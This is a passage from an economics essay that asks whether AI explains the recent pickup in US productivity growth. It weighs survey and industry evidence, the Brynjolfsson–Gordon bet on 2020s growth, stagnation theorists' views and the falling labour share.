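Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judge, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects earlier causes. They find that AI use is growing rapidly, although most firms still use it lightly or not at all. Effects on employment also look small and mixed, with some sign of harm to people early in their careers. Even so, they think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.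 They completed most of the analysis in June 2026, so it does not cover the newest models.

AI is unlikely to explain the whole pickup. Growing at 2.2% instead of 1.5% for four years leaves output per hour roughly 2.8% higher. In a well-known workplace study, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. If AI raised output by 15% wherever people used it, they would have had to use it in almost a fifth of all working hours to produce the 2.8% gain. That seems too much for a country where most firms make little use of AI, though it would not be absurd to credit AI with a third or a half of the gain.

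Comparing industries gives somewhat more support to the idea that AI has raised productivity growth. Syverson compared each sector's share of firms using AI in 2025 with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25. On average, contributions rose more in sectors that used more AI, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Retailing is the main exception, with a large acceleration and little AI use. Without it, the correlation more than doubles and chance becomes a much less likely explanation. Syverson calls dropping it "thin statistical ice", and he is right to be wary, since removing the point that fits worst will improve any correlation. A sector full of software firms might also have sped up after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the move to remote work.

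Total factor productivity rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service's summary of the official report. These most recent industry figures don't look like the effect of a technology spreading through the whole economy.

Executives also report little effect so far. Nicholas Bloom, who had helped to measure the fall in research productivity, surveyed firms in several rich countries with Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero and others. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) reports that about 70% of the firms were using AI, but over 80% had seen no effect on either productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year, which is close to Tyler Cowen's guess. Managers' forecasts are not hard evidence, but people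 who had just bought the technology had no obvious reason to understate its effects. *Q1 2026* (2026), a bulletin on American productivity published in May, describes adoption as limited, with early signs of benefit at a few large firms outside the technology industry.

Several of these findings could change quickly. Syverson writes that AI may be contributing now even if something else started the acceleration, and that the longer fast growth lasts, the more plausible it becomes that AI is an important cause. Because of the J-curve, he would not treat slow growth in the next few years as evidence that AI had failed.

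### Building data centres and using AI

AI affects the economy both through the enormous sums companies are spending to build data centres and through other firms' use of the services those centres provide. The two effects are easy to confuse. Only the use of AI increases what hairdressers, lawyers or hauliers produce in an hour, but the construction shows up in the statistics first.

If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre in Ohio, including $6 billion on imported chips, GDP rises by $4 billion, because imports are not American output. Whether productivity rises depends on how many hours of work it took to produce that $4 billion. If the builders and engineers produce $100 an hour and so does everyone else, output per hour does not change. GDP has grown because more people were working, or because people were working on this instead of something else.

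A data centre counts as capital once it is running, so total factor productivity (TFP) rises only if the service is worth more to customers than it costs to supply.

The construction boom cannot explain the fast growth of 2024. In its detailed figures for that year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.3 points of the 2.7% growth in capital services to information-processing equipment, the category that includes servers. That contribution had fallen for two years running. Capital has a weight of about 0.4 in output growth, so this equipment added little more than 0.1 points. Software and research contributed much more. Detailed figures for 2025 are not out yet, but preliminary ones show capital per hour adding 0.9 points to productivity growth, down from 1.1 in 2024. Data centres under construction do not yet provide services, so their effect may come later.

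Growth in total factor productivity (TFP), where the benefit of using AI ought to appear, slowed by about half in 2025. One year's figure is weak evidence, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if AI had begun that year to transform the firms using it.

Companies that sell AI make a third contribution. Carollo and colleagues note that these companies already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. A company with a few thousand employees and billions in sales raises average output per hour even if its customers gain nothing. The researchers also find that data centres have driven up the price of memory chips and other components, and that software has become more expensive, perhaps partly because it now includes AI features. If statisticians treat some of that improvement as inflation, they understate real output, as they once did with personal computers.

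### The bet on the 2020s

Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon turned their old argument into a public bet. Brynjolfsson wins if official output per hour in the American nonfarm business sector grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the beginning of 2020 to the end of 2029. That threshold is about midway between the 1.5% average of 2007–2019 and the 2.2% average since 1947. The stake is a few hundred dollars, and the winnings go to charity.

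By the third quarter of 2026, six and three-quarter years after the end of 2019, growth had averaged 2.2% a year. Ignoring compounding, Brynjolfsson needs 18 points of growth over ten years (10 × 1.8) and already has 14.85 (6.75 × 2.2). He needs another 3.15 points in the remaining three and a quarter years, or just under 1% a year. Gordon needs growth to stay below that rate. The table shows the average for the decade, with compounding, at different growth rates for the remaining years.

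| Growth to the end of 2029 (% a year) | Average for the decade (%) | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | Gordon |
| 1.0 | 1.8 | Brynjolfsson, just |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | Brynjolfsson |
| 2.2 | 2.2 | Brynjolfsson |
| 3.0 | 2.5 | Brynjolfsson |

Productivity growth could fall back to its 2007–2019 average and Brynjolfsson would still win comfortably. Gordon needs roughly a repeat of 2006–2016, when output per hour in the whole economy grew by 0.97% a year. A recession might not help him, since layoffs can raise average productivity, as Cowen pointed out in 2011. Revisions are probably his best hope. If the bureau cut average growth so far back to 2.0%, its level before the March change to hours, Brynjolfsson would need 1.4% a year to win, and the outcome would be uncertain again.

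A win for Brynjolfsson would be little evidence about AI's effect on growth. He expected AI and related technologies to bring faster growth, but he was probably ahead of the 1.8% line before ChatGPT existed. The bet tests Gordon's forecast of slow growth much better than it tests Brynjolfsson's explanation for fast growth. Even if productivity growth only stays at 2.2%, Gordon's forecast will have been too low.

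### What the stagnation theorists say now

Cowen was the first to change his mind, declaring in 2021 that the great stagnation was ending, partly because mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 had been developed so quickly. His timing looks good in hindsight, but the vaccines are a doubtful cause of any recovery in productivity. A vaccine that saves hundreds of thousands of lives hardly raises output per hour, except by letting people go back to work.

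In 2011 Cowen told his critics to look at TFP, so it is a fair test of his thesis. TFP has grown 1.0% a year since 2019, twice the 0.5% that Alexander Field estimated for 1973–95 and about half his 1.9% for 1948–73. By that standard the stagnation has eased but not ended. Cowen thinks it is over, yet his later guess that AI will add half a percentage point a year is modest. Added to the 2007–2019 average, it would bring growth in output per hour to 2.0% a year, which is below the rate since 2019.

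Peter Thiel still believes the stagnation thesis. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, he compared AI to the internet of the late 1990s and guessed that it might add about one percentage point a year to growth for 10 or 15 years. He also argued that people talk about AI so much because there is little progress elsewhere, and he doubted that a lack of intelligence is what holds society back.

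Thiel, who thinks the stagnation continues, expects twice as much growth from AI as Cowen, who thinks the stagnation is ending. They mean different things by "stagnation". An extra percentage point of growth would satisfy an economist who looked only at productivity, but Thiel would still object that there is no cure for dementia. This makes his position hard to refute with GDP figures, even though he himself used income figures in 2011 to argue that progress had slowed.

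Gordon has looked for causes of the pickup other than AI. In a 2022 study with Hassan Sayed, he found that the gains of the early pandemic came from service industries whose staff could work from home, while productivity did badly in goods production and in services that require personal contact. Remote work depended on the internet, so the gain can be read as a delayed benefit of the digital revolution that Gordon had called mature. It could also be a one-time gain, like those he describes in his history of plumbing and air travel. If so, productivity growth should have slowed again once offices had adjusted to remote work. It was still above 2% in 2026, which is evidence that something else also contributed.

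### Services, factories and pay

Some writers expect stagnation to continue regardless of progress in AI. An April 2026 article in the socialist magazine Jacobin argued that it will because services make up most of a rich economy and are hard to make more productive. Thiel's calculation about shrinking manufacturing rests on the same idea.

That calculation assumed fast productivity growth in factories, which recent American figures don't show. Between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2026, output per hour rose by only 0.5% a year in manufacturing, compared with 2.1% in nonfarm business, though the comparison is inexact because the bureau measures factory output differently. From 2007 to 2019, manufacturing growth was just 0.1% a year. Factories have been holding the average down for almost twenty years, and services must have produced most of the recent improvement. Two of those services,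 wholesaling and retailing, stand out in the industry figures.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. Shops and warehouses mostly move goods, and firms can reorganise them around scanners, software and robots. Teaching and nursing are harder to change, and the headline figure leaves out many of the people who do them. It covers only the nonfarm business sector, which accounts for about 76% of GDP and excludes government and non-profit institutions. These run most American schools and many of the hospitals. If productivity in the remaining 24% didn't grow, 2.2% growth in business would mean only about 1.7% for the whole economy, well below the 2.8% Gordon found for 1920–1970, which included government.

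Workers' pay has also lagged behind the faster growth in productivity. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay and benefits rose by 1.0% after inflation, less than half as fast as output per hour. Labour's share of business output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. If that share keeps falling, productivity growth could return to its old pace while median income, Cowen's main evidence for stagnation in 2011, hardly rises.
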